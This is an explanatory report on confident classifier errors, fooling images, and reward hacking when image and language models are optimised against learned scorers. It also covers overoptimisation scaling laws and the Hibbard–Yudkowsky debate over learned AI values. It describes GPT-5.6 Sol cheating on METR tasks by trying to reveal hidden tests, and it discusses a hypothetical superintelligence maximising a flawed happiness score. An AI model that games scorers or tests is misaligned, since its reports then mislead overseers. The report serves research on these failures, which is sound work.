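In the hate-speech task, the classifier was wrong on 27% of the pages people submitted, compared with 9% of pages in a random sample spread evenly over its confidence levels. For a second classifier, which detected adult content, the figures were over 25% and 16%. In about a quarter of the errors that people found, the classifier had passed an offensive page as harmless with 100% confidence. Most of the errors in the random samples were near misses.

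Attenberg and colleagues then tested whether these errors were isolated. They trained a new model only on errors people had found, to tell missed offensive pages from false alarms, and tested it on other errors people had found. It did well, so the errors probably had something in common. But it did poorly on the errors from the random sample, and a model trained on the random sample's errors did poorly on the ones people had found. People had apparently found whole kinds of error that the usual check, a random sample, missed. The errors people found may be similar partly because workers given the same task may think of the same kinds of page.

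Confident errors also clustered when nobody was paid to look for them. Lakkaraju and colleagues trained classifiers on black dogs and non-black cats, then took the test photographs confidently labelled "cat" and grouped them by similarity. One group contained white chihuahuas and another brown dogs. The researchers measured how evenly the errors were spread across the groups using entropy, which is lower when a few groups hold most of the errors. In this collection and three collections of text, entropy was 32% to 37% lower than when they assigned items to groups at random. A gap in the training data can therefore produce clusters of similar, confident errors, though the researchers had created the gaps themselves in three of the four collections.

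Coherence helps find more errors of the same kind, but not necessarily other kinds. When Bansal and Weld looked at the first five errors that the best strategy of this type would find in the cat and dog photographs, most were tabby cats near a cage. They proposed rewarding a search for covering different blind spots instead of counting every error equally.

### Why testing misses what a search finds

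Suppose a network confidently sees a face in some set of faceless images, and a camera produces an image from that set once in a billion pictures. The expected number of such images among a million test photographs is

1,000,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 = 0.001

About 999 out of 1,000 test sets would contain none of these unnatural inputs, so the network could label every test photograph correctly and still label such inputs as faces or people.

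A search can find the image without waiting for a camera to produce it. In an idealised search, each step uses the score to discard the worse half of the remaining candidates. After 30 steps, 1/2³⁰ of the candidates remain, or about one in 1.07 billion. If the bad images were a thousand times rarer, testers would need a thousand times as many photographs, but the search would need only about ten more steps.

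Real searches are less efficient, but they can still succeed within a few hundred steps. Hein and colleagues needed 200 steps to make networks classify noise with nearly full confidence. Nguyen and colleagues fooled a digit network in fewer than 50 generations, although one generation can involve many images. The clearest comparison between random sampling and search is Gilmer and colleagues' two-sphere experiment, in which a network made no errors on 20 million random points but a search still found errors.

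Test accuracy is a poor guide to behaviour under search because it weights each kind of image by how often it appears in the test data. Images with a combined probability of one in a billion can lower a network's expected accuracy by at most a billionth. A search for a high score ignores how common an image is, so it can end at those rare images. Dietterich similarly argues that in optimisation generally, the best solution according to a model often lies at the edge of what is allowed, where the model is most likely to be wrong.

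*When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (2025) defines unknown unknowns as situations missing from a learning program's model, and assumes that with high probability none of them is worth more than the average known one. We can't assume the same of a classifier's scores, because unfamiliar images can score higher than real photographs.

The halving argument holds only if the score gives the search some guidance. If the images around the bad set all scored the same, a search would do no better than random guessing.

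### What could someone have predicted?

Nguyen and colleagues write that their search might instead have produced recognisable pictures, as they had hoped, or nearly identical pictures for every label. It might also have got stuck at low confidence. So in 2014, fooling images were fairly close to unknown unknowns in the strict sense, even for researchers who already knew about adversarial perturbations.

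Today we can easily predict that an ordinary network will have fooling images. These images often transfer between networks, and on digits the search still found them after repeated retraining. On ImageNet, however, one round of retraining largely stopped the search from succeeding, so it is safer to predict that fooling images exist than that a particular search will find them.

Predicting *which* images will fool a network is harder. Separate searches often produced different pictures for the same ImageNet label. For the digits 9, 6 and 2, however, independent searches arrived at similar designs, and both the original network and a separately trained one labeled them as those digits with at least 99% confidence. Someone who had seen these designs could have predicted some of the second network's errors without running a search on it.

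Even the images that transferred were partly fitted to one network. When two networks of the same design gave an image the same label, the network used in the search was more confident in over 92% of cases. Blind spots in ordinary data are also partly known and partly unknown. Someone who finds a white dog labelled "cat" can check other white dogs for the same error, but the error gives no clue to where the next blind spot is.

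### A classifier that distrusts its training set

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, uses a thought experiment to explore whether a classifier could notice such errors without help. He imagines himself as a well-intentioned image classifier that knows its training set may mislead it, and asks what he could do about it. He warns that picturing a program as a person can be misleading, so any resulting ideas need checking against real systems.

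Armstrong's first example is the network whose generated dumbbells came with an arm attached. He would treat the training photographs as evidence of what people mean by "dumbbell", not as a definition. He would look for every feature that sets those photographs apart and split the category into, say, "metal with knobs" and "flexed arm". A picture of a bare arm would match the second description but not the first. He could then flag the picture, answer "don't know" if that were allowed, or ask a person which feature matters.

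The same check would catch the white dog, which has a cat's colour but a dog's nose, if the classifier represents noses. Dietterich (2024) says in *AI in Open Worlds* that networks trained on labels learn only the features needed to separate those labels. If colour is enough, the network may have no second feature that could conflict with it. Dietterich expects models trained on very broad data to represent much more of the world, which would make Armstrong's check more practical.

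A classifier could also flag images that seem unfamiliar. Dietterich's group tried this in the insect task by rejecting low-confidence images. When they balanced the two kinds of error, the rule rejected about 20% of the familiar insects and accepted about 20% of the unfamiliar objects.

A better signal is the highest logit, which is usually lower for unfamiliar objects. In results Dietterich reports, the chance that a random unfamiliar image had a lower top logit than a random familiar one ranged from 73% to 91%, compared with 50% for guessing. He explains that the network detects the absence of familiar features, not the presence of strange ones, so it would still label an elephant with wings as an elephant.

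This signal fails badly on fooling images, because raising a logit makes an image seem more familiar. A threshold on softmax confidence has a similar weakness. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) reports that such a threshold helps somewhat with unknown objects but doesn't solve the problem of fooling images.

Armstrong suggests also flagging unduly high scores and patterns of internal activity that are unusual for the label. Both checks would probably catch searches that aren't designed to evade them. But a search can stop before the score becomes suspicious, and model metamers show that an unrecognisable image can closely reproduce the activity that a real photograph causes in one layer.

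*Open-Category Classification* proposes changing the training instead, to penalise a classifier for the share of all possible images that it gives a known label. The classifier would have to give each label only to images close to that label's examples, and label the rest "unknown". One can calculate the share exactly for a simple decision tree, but doing so for a network is much harder, and according to the proposal, sampling random images would reveal little. The proposal includes no experiment.

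Armstrong finds adversarial perturbations harder to deal with when he imagines himself as the classifier. He could attack himself and learn what the resulting images have in common. But if someone adds faint noise to a picture of a panda and he then sees a gibbon, he can't tell from his training data alone that people would ignore the noise. The relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues supports this worry, since many perturbations contain patterns that do predict the label. A classifier would need some information about which differences matter to people.

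### Which errors deserve the name?

The best argument for calling all these errors unknown unknowns is that knowing they exist doesn't tell an engineer which images to block. Test accuracy doesn't reveal them, and retraining on past examples may leave other errors in place. Lakkaraju and colleagues add that a model can't detect its own confident errors, so someone has to supply the true labels. When one mistake could be catastrophic, knowing only that errors exist may not help much.

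On the other hand, an engineer who knows how a classifier works can predict that a search will exploit whatever features separate the labels. The engineer can also run that search with a short program before releasing the network and collect as many examples as needed, so it is strange to call these errors unanticipated.

For everyday objects, the answer depends on the error. A face in a wall socket is easy to anticipate because people see it too. Qwen2-VL's report of a person in a patch of flat colour, which a control test revealed, is a much better candidate for an unknown unknown. Developers expect more surprises in ordinary photographs. Android Police's *Machine learning faces its toughest challenge yet discerning doughnuts from bagels* (2021) reports that Google invited the public to search a large photo collection for confident errors involving 24 labels. Google's examples included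 rare objects and familiar ones seen from confusing angles.

Adversarial perturbations fit the term "unknown unknowns" least well. Engineers expect them in any ordinary network and can usually compute one in a few gradient steps. The exact pixel changes are unpredictable only because nobody has computed them yet.

Fooling images are known unknowns in Rumsfeld's sense, though not in the sense based on a model's confidence. It is possible to predict that they exist and that they will have certain features, such as repeated parts of the labelled object, but usually not what the finished picture will look like. Someone who searches for the image that an ordinary network scores highest as a face, with no other constraint on the image, should expect a picture that people wouldn't call a face.

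## What happens when a system optimises against a learned scorer?

Engineers often tune a trained image generator to score well on a second network that has learned to predict which pictures people will like. In this form of reinforcement learning, the generator draws several pictures for a prompt, the second network scores them, and the training program changes the generator's weights to make high-scoring pictures more likely. The generator can already draw recognisable things, and the tuning changes how it draws instead of changing pixels directly, so the results rarely look like static, though they go wrong in other ways.

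### Image generators tuned for a high score

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) tuned the generator Janus-Pro against three scorers. The first, HPS, is a version of CLIP trained on people's preferences between pictures. The second, Grounding DINO, is an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present. The third, ORM, is a vision-language model that judges whether a picture matches its prompt.

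Tuning on HPS produced vivid, oversaturated colours, and the researchers' measurements began to collapse soon after step 1,200 of about 3,000. Tuning on the detector or on ORM produced simple scenes built around the requested objects, and beauty scores fell. With every scorer, and with HPS and the detector combined, the generator produced errors such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and, in one case, a human body merged with a bear's head.

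To find out why the scorers didn't prevent this, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures. Both pictures in a pair had the same prompt, but only one had visible flaws of this kind. The table shows how often each scorer gave the picture without these flaws the higher score.

| Scorer | Flawless picture higher | Tie | Flawed picture higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 |
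| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 |

HPS did little better than chance, and the detector usually gave both pictures the same score. The warped rackets therefore appear simply because they barely lower the generator's score, whereas tuning adds garish colours because bright colours raise the HPS score.

The researchers' remedy is ArtifactReward. They ask a vision-language model whether a picture contains unrealistic flaws and use the probability of "no" as an extra score. They first refined the question automatically on about 200 example pictures. On a separate benchmark, adding this score to HPS raised realism from 0.45 to 0.58 but lowered beauty from 0.61 to 0.55. The untuned generator had scored 0.36 for realism and 0.38 for beauty, so tuning on HPS alone had already improved both scores. ArtifactReward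 still ranked 39 flawed pictures above flawless ones, and longer tuning might exploit those errors too.

The direction of the drift depends on the scorer. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) also got oversaturated pictures when they optimised against a version of HPS, but they got unnaturally dark ones with a scorer called UnifiedReward. Both scorers are supposed to reflect what people like, so the different results suggest errors in the scorers rather than a real preference for such pictures.

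Wang and colleagues also explain how small errors can have large effects. The training method they studied compares pictures drawn for the same prompt, using

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose four pictures score 0.300, 0.301, 0.302 and 0.303. Their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 would give the same advantages, so a difference that may be noise changes the generator as much as one a hundred times larger.

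In Pref-GRPO, another network compares the pictures two at a time, and each picture's share of wins replaces its score. Wang and colleagues report that this substantially reduced the drift. However, if the network ranks the four pictures consistently, their shares are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which the formula turns into the same four advantages as before, so the method can't work just by spreading the scores out. A likelier reason, which they also give, is that a network can judge which of two similar pictures is better more reliably than it can score each one separately.

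*Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) describes a generator that, late in tuning, started to add people to its pictures without being asked, a form of drift that resembles the errors this report began with. Its pictures also drifted towards the style of animation. Limiting how far each update could move the generator, and how far it could move from its original version, delayed both problems.

In *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025), human judges rated image quality lower after tuning on PickScore, another scorer of human preference, than before. As a remedy, the paper proposes an adversarial reward, in which the scorer keeps learning from the generator's latest pictures, much as the discriminator does in a GAN. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) criticises methods that use one constant for every prompt, because the highest score a picture can reach differs between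 prompts.

### Teaching a simulated robot to kneel

Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, got better results from a learned scorer. They used CLIP to teach poses to a simulated humanoid robot. They described each pose in a sentence, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", so nobody had to define kneeling in terms of joints and angles. The reward at each moment was CLIP's score for how well an image of the robot matched the sentence.

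The robot learned five of eight poses perfectly: kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising its arms and doing the splits. It put its hands on its hips in 64% of attempts and never crossed its arms or stood on one leg. One of the researchers judged 100 recordings per pose, counting an attempt as a success if the robot held the pose at least half the time.

For each pose, the researchers tested the version of the robot's controller that had reached the highest CLIP score. In five cases, the highest-scoring behaviour that training found was also the right one. In Freiberger and colleagues' search, by contrast, CLIP gave an unrecognisable image a higher score for "Mona Lisa" than the painting itself. The results probably differ because the robot could move only its limbs. No arrangement of arms and legs can produce an image of static, so training couldn't reach most of the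 images on which CLIP fails.

The researchers blame the failures mainly on CLIP's limited ability to distinguish similar poses. A robot with its arms crossed looks much like one that is just standing. Standing on one leg may have been physically impossible, because the simulated robot has round feet.

The robot never learned to kneel with the three smaller CLIP models, but it succeeded every time with the largest. This jump would have been hard to predict, because the agreement between CLIP's scores and human labels had improved smoothly with model size. Success also depended on realistic graphics. With the simulator's original colours, the robot succeeded only 36% of the time, even with the largest model. More realistic colours raised this to 91%, and a better camera angle raised it to 100%.

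Rocamonde and colleagues expect larger models to remove many of these failures, but they leave the effect of stronger optimisation to future work. Their experiment shows that a learned scorer can be a good target when the search stays within images the scorer handles well.

### A formula for overoptimisation

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the true quality of a language model's answers changes as the model is optimised against a learned scorer. Human ratings are expensive, so they used a large scorer with 6 billion weights in place of human raters. The large scorer labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller scorers on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised a language model against a small scorer and used the large one to measure the "true" quality of its answers.

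To describe how far the model had moved, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probability that the optimised model gives an answer with the probability that the original model gave it:

divergence = the average, over the optimised model's answers, of log(new probability / old probability)

d = √divergence

The logarithm here is the natural one. The divergence is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows as the new model favours answers that the original rarely gave. With quality measured from the original model's average, the researchers found that

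best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

*R* is the true quality, and α and β are constants fitted separately for each method. In best-of-n selection, a program generates *n* answers and keeps the one that the small scorer rates highest, without changing the model's weights. Its divergence is

log n − (n − 1)/n

For *n* = 1,000, the divergence is 6.91 − 1.00, or about 5.9, and *d* is about 2.4.

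Quality peaks where the slope of the best-of-n formula, α − 2βd, is zero:

d = α/(2β)

Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.25, values chosen only for easy arithmetic. Quality then peaks at *d* = 2, which means choosing the best of about 147 answers, and is 1.0 higher than at the start. The gain falls to 0.95 with 1,000 answers and 0.66 with 60,000, even though the small scorer's average rating of the selected answer keeps rising. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers goes past the peak whenever α is less than about 4.9 times β.

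The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to *n* = 1,000 and then tested it up to 60,000, so its accuracy there was a real prediction. For reinforcement learning, quality peaks at

d = e^(α/β − 1)

and falls back to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance, compared with twice the peak distance for best-of-n. The two distances aren't directly comparable, because reinforcement learning used far more divergence to produce similar changes in quality.

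Scoring errors that follow a bell curve and are unrelated to quality could slow improvement, but they can't explain why quality falls instead of levelling off. Any scorer makes errors, so choosing the highest score partly selects answers whose errors happen to be favourable. But if errors of this kind varied as much as quality does, about half of each gain in score would still be a gain in quality.

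Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall to answers unlike the scorer's training data, similar to the high-scoring picture at *x* = 10 in the bell-curve example. For instance, if longer answers were better in the training data, the scorer may keep giving higher scores to longer answers even after the extra length stops improving them. Larger scorers had a smaller β, meaning that quality fell less. More training data also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the scorers were barely better than chance. Increasing the language model from 1.2 to 6 billion weights hardly changed where quality peaked, but the researchers tried only those two sizes.

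These results are limited because the stand-in for human judgement was a neural network of the same family as the small scorers and may share some of their errors. The formulas also can't account for cases where the human labels fail to reflect what people want.

### What has later work changed?

Some training methods skip the separate scorer and adjust a language model directly on people's choices between answers, but this doesn't remove the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality using GPT-4's comparisons and found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for the length of answers didn't stop the decline in quality and may have made it worse, so length isn't the whole explanation.

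*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which optimising against an imperfect scorer, for example by best-of-n selection, must eventually reduce true quality. It also introduces HedgeTune, a method for choosing how strongly to optimise without reaching that point.

Gao and colleagues had no clear formula for the effect of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their simplified model, the gain in true quality is at most

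σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here *K* is the permitted divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the scorer, σ is the standard deviation of quality among answers, and *p* is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms in the brackets limits the gain. If *p* is 1, increasing *M* 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises the limit set by the data from 3.8σ to only 5.2σ.

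The simplified model treats the quality of each answer as unrelated to that of any other, so a comparison gives no information about answers outside it. Real scorers do generalise to new answers, so Aouad and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they trained small scorers on labels from a much larger one, with 70 billion weights, that stood in for people. The highest quality reached rose roughly in line with √log *M*, which explained 99.2% of the variation for the smallest scorer. A formula using log *M* explained 99.0%, so that result alone doesn't show which is right, but both fitted much better than steady growth with *M*. When the labels contained no noise, √log *M* had a clearer advantage for the larger of the trained scorers.

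### When does staying close to the original help?

A scorer is usually most accurate on answers like those it learned from, many of which came from the original model. Engineers therefore often subtract a penalty for divergence:

maximise: average score − λ · divergence

A larger λ keeps the model closer to its original behaviour. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this worked much like stopping training early. The model moved less, but at any given distance from its original behaviour, its true quality was no better than without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

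In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study when the penalty protects against a flawed scorer. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which states that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They write the score as true quality plus an error, and show that whether the penalty protects depends on how rare very large errors are. An error distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of an extreme error shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve.

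Suppose the scorer's errors are heavy-tailed, so that the chance of an error of at least *t* is 1/*t*². An error of at least 1,000 then occurs in one in a million of the original model's answers. Errors that large average 2,000, so if training makes them occur once in a hundred answers, the average score rises by about 20, but the divergence from the original model is only about 0.08. If training instead produces errors of at least a million once in 100,000 answers, the average score also rises by about 20, with a divergence of about 0.00015. Almost every answer is the same as before, so true quality hardly changes despite the higher score, and the penalty for divergence is very small.

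With a light tail, the same trick requires a large divergence. If the chance of an error of at least *t* is e^(−t), raising the average score by 20 this way takes a divergence of about 20, however large *t* is. Kwa and colleagues prove that if quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty can raise true quality without limit. The independence condition is hard to meet. In the earlier example, a scorer that overrates long answers makes errors that depend on the answer itself, and those errors may grow as quality falls.

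The researchers also tested two scorers for language models. Most of the scores they sampled looked light-tailed, although one scorer's results on random text were ambiguous. They then searched for text with an unusually high score. If the highest-scoring text they found made up 1% of answers, the average score would rise by only about 0.02, at a divergence of about 13.4, more than twice that of best-of-1,000. This suggests the failure wasn't an immediate danger for those scorers, but the tests can't rule it out for others.

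The proof shows that a model with a high score and no gain in quality can exist despite the penalty, but it doesn't show that training will find one. Capping the score also prevents this particular failure. A face probability, for example, can't exceed 100%, so its errors can't be extreme in this sense. But the highest-scoring picture still may not be a face, since a picture that looks like nothing can score 99.99%.

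Current language models also exploit scoring programs that are not learned. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, detected more frequent cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup. The cheating included attempts to reveal a task's hidden tests. METR estimated that the model could complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, or more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considers neither figure reliable.

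## Do face classifiers show that learned values would fail?

Long before anyone measured overoptimisation, people were arguing about whether a learned scorer could safely set an AI's goals. In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed giving machines values by training them to recognise human happiness, partly from faces. The resulting dispute has lasted more than twenty years, mostly in emails, blog posts and comment threads.

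### Happiness as a reward

Hibbard wanted an alternative to fixed laws for machines, such as those Isaac Asimov wrote for his fictional robots. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006) quotes Hibbard's plan at length in the email *Re: Two draft papers*. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire the result into much more intelligent machines, so that human happiness rewarded them and unhappiness punished them. The machines would also learn to predict people's future happiness and use the predictions as values. In this plan, the recogniser is a learned scorer, and the intelligent machine is the process that tries to raise the recogniser's output.

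Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, had objected in 2003 that vast numbers of tiny mannequins would also satisfy such a recogniser. Hibbard (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, replied that an intelligent mind builds a model of the world, in which human happiness goes with family, food, freedom and friends, rather than just reacting to a signal. A baby starts by valuing warmth and milk and develops a rich attachment to its mother. Hibbard added that he loves the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but has never considered replacing her with a doll and a tape recording. This is a fair description of people, but his argument assumes that a machine's values would grow as a child's do.

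In a book chapter drafted in 2006, Yudkowsky gave a new version of the objection: a network might put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same class as a smiling person, and a powerful AI hard-wired to that network might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard (2006) answered in an email, *Re: Two draft papers*, that anyone able to build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he called the scenario contradictory because the AI would have to be clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a face.

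There is no contradiction if the recogniser is hard-wired, meaning that it is a separate part that stops learning early. As Yudkowsky put it, "The AI *is* the code." The machine doesn't get to inspect its recogniser and reject it if it seems faulty. A more intelligent machine could know exactly what its builders had meant and still receive its reward from the faulty part. Yudkowsky also argued that nobody would correct the error in time, because a young AI can't make molecular smileys and a superintelligent one would no longer depend on its builders' approval.

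Hibbard had already rejected hard-wired recognition in his second email, in favour of a plan from 2004 in which the machine keeps learning to recognise people and their happiness. The people it currently recognises would reward it for getting this right. Yudkowsky's second reply describes the corresponding failure, in which tiny speakers chirp "Yes! Good job!" The plan is also circular, because if the recogniser ever counted a mannequin as a person, the mannequin's agreement would help train the recogniser.

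In his third email, Hibbard argues that people broadly agree on what a human being is, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to classify as they do if it were rewarded for agreeing with them. Setting up that reward is the difficult part, since someone still has to give the machine a measure of "agreeing with people" that a molecular speaker can't satisfy. The two sides were closer on the need for caution. In *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser reports that Hibbard agreed it would take careful effort for very capable AI to turn out well for humanity.

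### What the training pictures leave open

Yudkowsky (2008) sets out the objection in full in *Magical Categories*, beginning with a story that he says may not be true. Researchers train a network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone, and it labels another 100 photographs correctly. But the Pentagon finds that it does no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

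Yudkowsky then counts the possible images and concepts. A black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 such images. A concept classifies every possible image as "yes" or "no", so there are 2^(2^65,536) concepts. The numbers are smaller for a four-pixel image, which has 16 possible versions and 65,536 possible concepts. Labelling ten of the 16 images still leaves 64 concepts that fit the labels, and each unlabelled image is a "yes" under half of them and a "no" under the other half. Which of these concepts is learned therefore depends on the learning method's built-in tendency to favour some concepts over others, which researchers call its inductive bias.

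Suppose an AI has learned "smile" from three smiling faces, with frowns, cats, a boat and a car as counterexamples. Years later it encounters a molecular smiley face. The training pictures are consistent with either calling this a smile or not. Hibbard would immediately say it isn't one, but Yudkowsky thinks that's because Hibbard knows what he wants the AI to do. Someone with a different task, such as sorting paintings, might say that the *Mona Lisa* is obviously smiling, although she is only paint.

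Telling two things apart is therefore different from classifying them correctly. A superintelligence could easily tell a smiley from a human face, just as it could tell apart two photographs of the same person. One reply in the essay's discussion adds the case of someone who smiles after a fire has burned half their face. That smile is unusual too, but noticing this doesn't settle whether it counts.

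The counting argument is weaker than it seems, because an enormous number of concepts also fit the training data for ordinary photographs, yet networks label new photographs well. Their inductive bias must therefore often match ours. How far the match extends is an empirical question, and later experiments support Hibbard and Yudkowsky on different points. Hibbard was right that a network can learn to distinguish people from things that merely look like faces, since the detector RetinaFace found a human face in only about 1% of such objects. Yudkowsky was right that accuracy on familiar cases is a poor guide to what a search for high-scoring inputs will find. Nguyen and colleagues' fifteenth digit network, trained on the images that fooled its predecessors, still accepted new fooling images. If someone had run Hibbard's plan on an early image network, the winning pattern would more likely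 have been something nobody recognises than a smiley.

*Magical Categories* makes a second objection that doesn't depend on classification errors. Suppose the AI's concept of a smile matched Hibbard's exactly. While the AI was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing people. Once it was powerful enough, it could force human faces into a permanent smile and copy them. The recogniser would have made no mistake, and the fault would lie in choosing to maximise smiles. Hibbard would answer that he proposed happiness, with faces as one sign of it. Fooling images are evidence about errors in a score, so they can't help decide whether a perfect score would measure the right thing.

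### Leaving out the nose

By 2022 neural networks could draw faces that people took for photographs. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, used this against another of Yudkowsky's arguments, that human value is "fragile". He had claimed that an AI given nearly all human values but not, say, boredom might fill the future with repeats of one excellent moment. Grace replied that one could call human faces fragile in the same way, because a face without a nose doesn't look normal, yet networks trained on faces don't leave out the nose. She showed eight generated faces, which she says she didn't cherry-pick, and recalled seeing only one that had gone badly wrong, with a face of neon green goo.

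Grace thinks someone writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom, much as a child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose. A network that learns from many examples makes different and usually smaller errors. She also doubts that small errors in values would be disastrous. People differ in their values, and one person might reach different conclusions depending on how they happened to reflect, so a range of values is acceptable. The question is whether the gap between the AI's values and ours, which she calls *d*, is small enough. Grace says it could be large if there are too few training examples, or if the AI pretends to have the intended values until it is free to act on others.

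Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, responded on Twitter with four short points, including "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". Asked what he meant, he said he took Grace to be arguing that AIs can work out what a face is. He agreed that they can, but said that if you ask them for "the faciest possible thing", the result doesn't look much like a human face. He called this one objection among many and praised Grace for publishing her view.

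The argument that followed is easier to judge in five steps. Stored copies of the discussion omit most names.

### 1. Nobody draws faces that way

The commenter cfoster0 replied that people don't use face generators to find a maximum. On this view, "most face-like" naturally means the picture at the centre of the generator's input space, which for StyleGAN2 is an ordinary face. Soares seemed to want the image with the highest face logit instead.

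This is correct about face generators, and "most face-like" can mean several things, which have different answers. But engineers maximise learned scores for other purposes, including the tuning that gave image generators garish colours and duplicated limbs. A defender of Soares pointed out that Grace's examples came from a GAN, which has a discriminator, and predicted that a search for the image the discriminator scored highest would find something horrifying, but nobody in the discussion ran that search.

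### 2. A goal needs a score that survives a search

Another commenter defended Soares by comparing faces with essays. To write a really good essay, you need to be able to tell how good an essay is, even when it is unlike any you have read. Knowing which essay is most probable doesn't help, because by some measures the most probable essay is a single word, or one word repeated.

A face generator turns random numbers into typical faces, and it can do this very well without anyone searching for its errors. A learned measure of human values would score descriptions of the world so that an AI could choose actions that score highly. Every time the AI used those scores to compare plans, it would also be searching for the measure's errors.

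This step shows that a model can produce good samples without being a safe target for optimization. But the two sides were arguing about different claims. Grace had claimed that learned models don't leave out important parts, and generated faces do support that. She hadn't claimed that face classifiers withstand a search. She went further, though, when she wrote that an AI which learned her values as well as networks learn faces might carry them out better than she does. Carrying out values means choosing between options, so the reliability of the score matters for that claim.

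How much optimisation a learned score must withstand is a separate question. Gao and colleagues found that moderate optimisation against a learned scorer improved true quality, though further optimisation reduced it, and a simulated robot learned to kneel using CLIP's scores as its reward. The essay comparison shows that a model's ability to generate good samples isn't evidence that it is a good target for optimisation, but it can't show that every learned target fails.

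### 3. Sampling can use a score without going to the maximum

Modern image generators do combine a score with a model of what is typical. A commenter who supported Grace proposed that an AI could plan in the same way, by sampling from the plans that are both realistic and likely to be good:

p(plan | good) ∝ p(plan) · p(good | plan)^k

The first factor is how often a model of realistic plans would produce the plan, and the second is the probability the scorer assigns to the plan being good. With *k* = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and a larger *k* gives the scorer more weight. The example uses three kinds of plan, with numbers chosen for illustration. The "fooling" plans are bad, but the scorer assigns a probability of 1 to their being good.

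| Kind of plan | Share of realistic plans | Scorer's probability of "good" | Share sampled, k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 10% | 50% | 10% | almost none |
| Good | 10% | 90% | 50% | 90% | 7% |
| Fooling | 1 in a billion | 100% | 1 in 180 million | 1 in 90 million | 93% |

A program that picked the highest-scoring plan would choose a fooling plan every time. The sampler at *k* = 2 almost never does, and nine in ten of its plans are good. Using more computing power to make the samples accurate doesn't change this, so the sampler's supporter is right that such a planner needn't drift towards the highest-scoring plan just because it becomes more powerful.

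The same commenter argued that the danger from a weak scorer is a realistic plan with a terrible outcome that the scorer can't recognise, like asking for a happy person and getting a lifelike picture of a corpse. Faulty sampling might also produce an unrealistic plan, like a picture of a distorted face, but that plan would fail harmlessly. If the commenter is right, the grotesque "faciest" image is a poor example of the danger, although the danger still comes from errors in the score.

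### 4. Staying typical costs quality

The sampler avoids fooling plans because they are rare in its model of realistic plans, and it would avoid an unusually good plan for the same reason. The defender of Soares thinks most good futures would look strange to us, so an AI limited to typical plans couldn't reach them. Giving the scorer more weight helps at first, but at *k* = 200 in the table the fooling plans dominate. The supporter of planning by sampling likewise observed that raising the weight on the score gives plans that score higher but are less realistic.

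Soares's defender also made a testable prediction about a diffusion model trained on every kind of picture except those with faces, then steered towards faces by a classifier. If the good results depend on faces already being typical, the model's pictures should be poor or nightmarish. Nobody in the thread reported running this test. Fort and Whitaker's experiment gives some reason to doubt the prediction, since CLIP scores guided a search to a recognisable volcano without a generator, though CLIP itself had learned from a very broad range of pictures.

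One reply was that the planning model could learn from its own simulated attempts, so that new kinds of plan gradually become typical. The other was that engineers would retrain the scorer at the same time, as they do with a GAN's discriminator. Both are reasonable for drawings, but a GAN's discriminator always has fresh photographs to learn from, while a scorer of plans needs someone to label which plans were good. Another commenter said that when the labels stop, the network that searches for high-scoring actions could keep searching after the scorer has stopped learning, and start to find actions that the scorer wrongly rates as good.

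Ege Erdil, who debated planning by sampling with its supporter, objected that a planner that only proposes what people would do can't find plans people wouldn't think of, and would repeat their mistakes. It might even rate "build a machine that maximises a score" as quite typical, because a person could well try that.

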